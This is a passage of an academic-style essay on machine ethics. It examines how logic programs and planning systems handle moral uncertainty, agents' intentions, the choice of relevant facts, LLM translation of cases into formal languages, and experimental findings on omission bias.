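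The usual way to include probabilities is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This requires a common scale for all harms, which is as hard to justify here as it was for comparing injuries with deaths. An absolute rule that forbids any chance of a violation needs no common scale, but it would forbid almost every action. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes another method, *hypothetical retrospection*, in which we imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose someone turns down an apple for a coin toss that could win a holiday in Hawaii, and loses. The decision was still reasonable, because a good chance of the holiday was worth more than an apple.

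Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, turn this into a program that generates an argument for each outcome of each option. An argument from another option defeats it, by a given moral theory, if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Did this outcome violate the theory when the other one didn't?
2. Was this option also more likely to violate the theory, judged beforehand?

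A utilitarian assessment compares both the utility of the outcome and the expected utility of the chosen option with those of the alternatives. Comparing expected utility avoids blaming an agent who made a reasonable choice but was unlucky.

### Whether to steal the insulin

Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extend the method to plans. Their main example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to take it. Each hour without insulin kills him with a probability of 60%, and his next delivery is two hours away. If each death has a utility of −10, the two simplest plans compare as follows:

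| Plan | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Both live | 16% | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies | 84% | −10 |
| Steal | Both live | 60% | 0 |
| Steal | Hal dies | 15% | −10 |
| Steal | Carla dies | 15% | −10 |
| Steal | Both die | 10% | −20 |

Waiting has an expected utility of −8.4, and stealing has one of −5. A utilitarian can therefore criticise Hal for waiting if he dies, but can't criticise him for stealing, even if both of them die. Someone who considers stealing absolutely wrong can criticise every outcome of stealing and no outcome of waiting.

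The program adds up the probability of justified criticism under each theory and chooses the plan with the lowest total. The user can also rank the theories. A lower-ranked theory can't criticise a plan that a higher-ranked theory prefers. Applying these definitions to the two plans gives:

| Theories | Wait | Steal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism only | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Ban on stealing only | 0 | 1 | Wait |
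| Both, with equal rank | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |
| Both, utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Both, ban first | 0 | 1 | Wait |

Equal rank favours the ban, because a theft that is certain to happen always scores 1. Hal would therefore have to wait even if waiting gave him a 99% chance of dying.

In a longer version, Hal has to reach Carla's house and search it before he can steal anything. Each step takes ten minutes, he has a 60% chance of dying at each one, and there is a 20% chance that someone catches him. Kolker and colleagues treat Hal's welfare and Carla's as separate theories of equal rank. The program chooses stealing, with a total of 0.109. Adding a ban on stealing, also of equal rank, raises the total to 0.237 but doesn't change the choice. The increase of 0.128 matches the probability that Hal survives two steps and escapes arrest (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8). The ban has little effect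 because Hal will probably die or be caught before he can break it. But someone who thinks stealing is absolutely wrong would presumably condemn the attempt as well.

The paper's text describes the total as a probability for each theory, but its formula counts every argument that defeats another. The published results fit the description in the text. By the formula, stealing in the short version would score 3, because if Hal waits, he can live, die in the first hour or die in the second, and each outcome provides an argument against stealing. Dividing the two hours into shorter steps would raise the score further.

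Such programs can therefore reason about risk, but someone still has to supply the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The 2023 program also accepts words instead of numbers, with "probable" standing for 75%, plus or minus 12 percentage points. It can put some harms in a class that outweighs all lower ones, which avoids specifying how many injuries equal a death. However, Kolker and colleagues point out that harms in the higher class then take priority however unlikely they are.

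### The same act for different reasons

A program couldn't infer why Hank acted, even with better information about the tracks. A causal model alone can't distinguish agents who do the same thing for different reasons, as the two versions of Ned in the loop case showed.

The problem affects omissions as much as acts. Suppose three people in Hank's position leave the switch alone, and the two people on the main track die each time. One of them believes it is wrong to send a trolley towards anybody. Another wants the two people dead but would otherwise save the larger number. The last one freezes in panic. We could represent the difference by adding an equation for the choice itself:

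```
change := side_empty             (won't endanger anyone)
change := ¬enemies_on_main       (wants the two dead)
change := false                  (freezes)
```

With the man on the side track and the enemies on the main track, all three equations make `change` false. They differ in other circumstances:

| Reason for standing still | If the side track were empty | If strangers were on the main track |
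|---|---|---|
| Won't endanger anyone | Changes the switch | Stands still |
| Wants the two dead | Stands still | Changes the switch |
| Freezes | Stands still | Stands still |

A logic-based agent can therefore represent some reasons if it models people's choices as well as the trolley. Modelling choices also helps with Ned's case. If the man on the loop tried to step off the track, Ned would have a reason to stop him only if Ned wanted the trolley to hit the man.

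The programmer still has to know which equation describes a given person, and one observed choice is seldom enough to tell. Some reasons also lead to the same choices in nearly all circumstances. For example, someone who rescues people out of concern and someone who does it for praise behave alike whenever others are watching.

Hansson's method counts intentions and virtues among the information about an outcome, so a rescue motivated by concern and one motivated by vanity would be different outcomes. This doesn't solve the problem, because the programmer still has to record the intention, which the program can't infer.

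A more radical reply is that permissibility doesn't usually depend on an agent's reasons. In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that intentions mainly affect what an action means and how much we should blame the agent. On this view, a spiteful Hank who saves two people acts permissibly, though we may think badly of him for it. I find this plausible for the bystander case, but it can't be used to defend a program that claims to implement double effect, because that doctrine makes intention a condition of permissibility.

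### Who decides which facts matter

A program can only consider facts that its programmer has included. Sarmiento and colleagues give the example of an agent deciding whether making a vaccine compulsory is permissible. At first, the conflict is between personal liberty and collective safety. The reasoning changes if many people are allergic to the vaccine, and changes radically if most of the allergic people have the same gender or ethnicity.

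Some invented numbers can help show why this is difficult for a program. A town has 10,000 inhabitants, and compulsory vaccination would prevent 50 deaths from the disease.

| What the model includes | Result of compulsory vaccination | Moral question |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty and safety | 50 fewer deaths | Is the protection worth the loss of liberty? |
| Allergies | 50 deaths prevented, 10 caused | May the town expose some people to a deadly risk to protect others? |
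| Who is allergic | The same, but all 10 belong to a minority of 500 | May it place that risk on one ethnic group? |

The cases in the last two rows have the same number of deaths, so a rule that uses only the number of deaths must give the same verdict in both.

Giving the minority a higher weight doesn't solve this. Berreby and colleagues' formula for the weight of an effect includes a weight for each group, so we could count each death in the minority as six. The ten deaths would then count as 60 and outweigh the 50 that the vaccine prevents. But the program would also have to save one member of the minority from a fire instead of five other people. The policy is objectionable because of how it distributes the risk, and a higher value for some lives doesn't express that.

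Sarmiento and colleagues attribute the current limits of computational ethics mainly to the lack of mechanisms for complex causal relationships. That seems right for the polluted lake, but not for the vaccine. The vaccine and the allergy cause each of the ten deaths whether the victims belong to one ethnic group or to many, so a perfect causal model could leave ethnicity out.

The programmer could add a rule that compares the risk in different groups. *Toward A Logical Theory Of Fairness and Bias* (2023) brings questions of fairness into formal logic. But the programmer would have to decide which groups to compare. A vaccine that harmed mostly people with one blood type would raise medical questions, but probably not the same suspicion of discrimination. The logic doesn't explain why ethnicity matters here in a way that blood type doesn't.

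The program's answer also depends on which options the programmer includes. If these are only compulsory and voluntary vaccination, the program can't output an exemption for people with allergies, even though this might be the obvious solution.

People also overlook relevant facts, so this limit isn't unique to logic programs. A reviewer can at least search a program's list of fluents, find nothing about ethnicity and ask why, which is harder to do with an official's private judgment. However, this check works only if the reviewer already suspects that ethnicity is relevant.

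### Translating cases into logic

Researchers write most of these cases by hand and usually know which verdict they want. Giving the expected verdict on a case written for the program is therefore an easy test, especially since encoding the footbridge case differently can reverse the verdict. To test the program on many ordinary situations, someone would have to translate each one into its formal language.

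Language models may be able to do some of this work. Ishay and Lee (2025), in *LLM+AL*, have a model translate puzzles into BC+, a relative of the action language C. The model first names the fluents and actions, then writes down relevant knowledge in English, including obvious facts that the puzzle leaves out, and turns this into causal laws. It then revises its program in response to error messages and the answers to sample questions. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, test six models on an easier task, translating only the goals of video game testers. The authors work for a company in the field. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives figures for PDDL on Planetarium, a benchmark that compares each translation with a correct one.

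| Task | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 puzzles into BC+ (Ishay and Lee) | Program runs | 7 before revision, 26 after |
| 30 puzzles into BC+ (Ishay and Lee) | Answer is correct | 5 before revision, 15 after |
| Planning problems into PDDL (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*) | Syntax is correct | Above 96% |
| Planning problems into PDDL (*Toward Safe LLM Agents*) | Meaning is correct | 24.8% to 34.2% |
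| Goals into PDDL (Balyo and colleagues) | Translation is correct | Above 92%, at best 96% |

The rows measure different things, so we can't rank the methods by them. Programs that run are often wrong. After revision, 11 of the 26 programs that ran in Ishay and Lee's study still didn't give the correct answer. People who knew what the right program looked like could repair each failure with two or three corrections on average.

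Ishay and Lee used models from 2024. Newer models are more capable, but in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found that translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 often passed all the automatic checks, including a review by a language model, but still matched the reference less reliably. Some mismatches may be harmless, because one problem can have several correct descriptions. But if a translator put the two people on the side track and the man on the main track, the program would run without errors and recommend the wrong action.

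De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, come closest to translating moral cases. They had a language model extract dilemmas from four classic novels and write each one as a premise P and two duties, D1 and D2. For Hank, this could be:

```
P:   (switched → man_dies) ∧ (¬switched → two_die)
D1:  ¬man_dies
D2:  ¬two_die
```

A solver then checked whether P is compatible with each duty but not with both together. Of 185 candidates, 156 (84%) passed. The solver had no access to the novel, so this pass rate doesn't measure the share of dilemmas that the model translated correctly.

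If the story mentioned a brake that would save everybody but the model omitted it, the three formulas above would still pass the check. If the model included the brake, Hank could fulfil both duties, so the solver would reject the candidate. The check therefore ensures a conflict between duties, as the researchers wanted for training a language model, but it can favour a mistranslation over a faithful version. None of these studies measures how often a translated moral case keeps all the relevant facts.

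### How people judge omissions

If these programs are meant to model human moral reasoning, we can also compare them with experimental results. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues present their logic as a cognitive theory and report that it predicted how people reason about syllogisms better than all 12 theories in an earlier comparison. For the trolley cases, however, they show only that the program can produce certain verdicts.

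Omissions are a good test because psychologists have studied them for decades. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991), Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked people about a tennis player whose opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. The player either recommends the dressing or says nothing when the opponent orders it himself. His intention and the result are the same in both versions, but participants often judged the recommendation to be worse, a tendency the researchers called *omission bias*. Those who judged it worse also tended to say that omissions don't cause outcomes.

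Later work mostly supports the finding. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-Inaction Asymmetries in Moral Scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants judged the harmful act about 0.45 standard deviations more immoral than the omission. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen rating of the act would be harsher than one of the omission about 62% of the time. A meta-analysis of 21 samples by Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) found the same average difference, but with a wide confidence interval (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias.

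To compare the encodings with these results, we need a pair of cases that differ only in whether Hank acts. Suppose the only person in danger is the man on the side track. In one case, the trolley is heading for the empty main track and Hank sends it towards the man. In the other, it is already heading for the man and Hank doesn't turn it away.

| Encoding | Hank sends the trolley | Hank lets it come |
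|---|---|---|
| Comparison of casualties | One unnecessary death | One unnecessary death |
| Omission events | Hank causes the death | Hank causes the death |
| NESS formalisation | Hank causes the death | Hank is not a cause |
| Do-no-harm principle for plans | Forbidden | Permitted |

The encodings either judge the action and the omission alike or condemn the action and excuse the omission. The experiments suggest something in between, since participants condemned the omission too, but less severely on average. A program would need degrees of wrongness to reproduce this. Kolker and colleagues take the first approach in their 2023 paper, where a library system has to decide whether to recommend a book. They count ignoring the book as an action and assess it in the same way as recommending it.

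In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) used pairs of scenarios on a website to compare three principles. Participants judged harmful acts to be worse than harmful omissions, harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, and harm through physical contact to be worse than harm without it. When asked to justify judging a pair differently, about 80% gave an adequate justification for acts and omissions and about 60% for contact, but only about a third did for means and side effects. A program that derives its verdicts from double effect may therefore predict what people say about the footbridge without describing how they reach that judgment. Almost all the encodings leave out physical contact, although it might explain part of the difference between Ian's push and Ned's lever.

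Critics doubt that the difference between acts and omissions is as fundamental as it looks. Willemsen and Reuter (2016), in *Is There Really an Omission Effect?*, argue that earlier experiments compared acts that broke one rule with omissions that broke a different, often weaker one. When they made the rules equivalent, the difference disappeared. This fits the proposal that norms help determine which omissions count as causes. Connolly and Reb (2003) also questioned earlier evidence that omission bias makes parents reluctant to vaccinate their children.

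Matching judgments about people, even perfectly, might be the wrong goal for a machine. In two online experiments with 316 participants, Malle and colleagues (2015) asked about a human and a robot who could sacrifice one person to save several. Participants more strongly expected the robot to make the sacrifice, and blamed it more than the human if it didn't. An encoding that fits people's judgments of Hank could therefore fail to fit their judgments of a robot at the same switch.

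### Popular judgment and moral correctness

A program's failure to match these experiments doesn't show that its moral judgments are wrong. A program that treats Hank's act and omission alike is more accurate than the participants if omission bias is a mistake, but less accurate if killing really is worse than letting die. The experiments can't settle which is true, and calling the participants' pattern of judgment a "bias" assumes that they are mistaken.

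Agreement with human judgments doesn't prove that a model is correct either. In *Answer Set Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright (2019) discusses an online experiment in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Most agreed that it should swerve and kill one person to save five, but most also preferred to spare women over men and people of high status over people of low status. A program that reproduced all these preferences would model the participants very well, but few people would want it to control a car.

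Consistent moral verdicts are not necessarily correct. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model by rewarding it for good moral arguments. After training, the model changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases when the researchers reversed the order of the options, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables also fell, from 56.5% to 53.4%. A logic program has the advantage that the order in which someone lists Hank's options doesn't affect its answer sets, but it will repeat a mistake in its rules just as consistently.

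### The case for explicit rules

Defenders of these programs can accept most of these limits and still find the programs useful. Writing a program requires stating assumptions that a verbal argument can leave vague. For example, it was clear only from the code that the footbridge verdict depended on treating the man's death as a direct effect. Someone who says that Ian "uses" the man may be making the same assumption without noticing.

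Explicit rules also let people compare moral theories on the same facts. In the insulin case, the probabilities are the same in every row of the second table, so the different choices must come from the theories and their ranking. Two people who disagree about Hal can find out whether they disagree about his chances of survival or about the importance of property.

Limarga, Song and colleagues express several ethical principles in the situation calculus, use them to check whether a plan is permissible, and propose general properties that such principles should have. Researchers can then assess a principle against these properties without first agreeing on the right verdict in each case. For example, no option should be better than itself, whatever one's view of killing, and a test for this property would have exposed the faulty `prefer` clause.

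The main weakness of this defence is that all the theories share the same model. If nobody has recorded who is allergic to the vaccine, utilitarianism, double effect and the do-no-harm principle will all leave out the risk to the minority, and comparing their verdicts won't reveal that it is missing.
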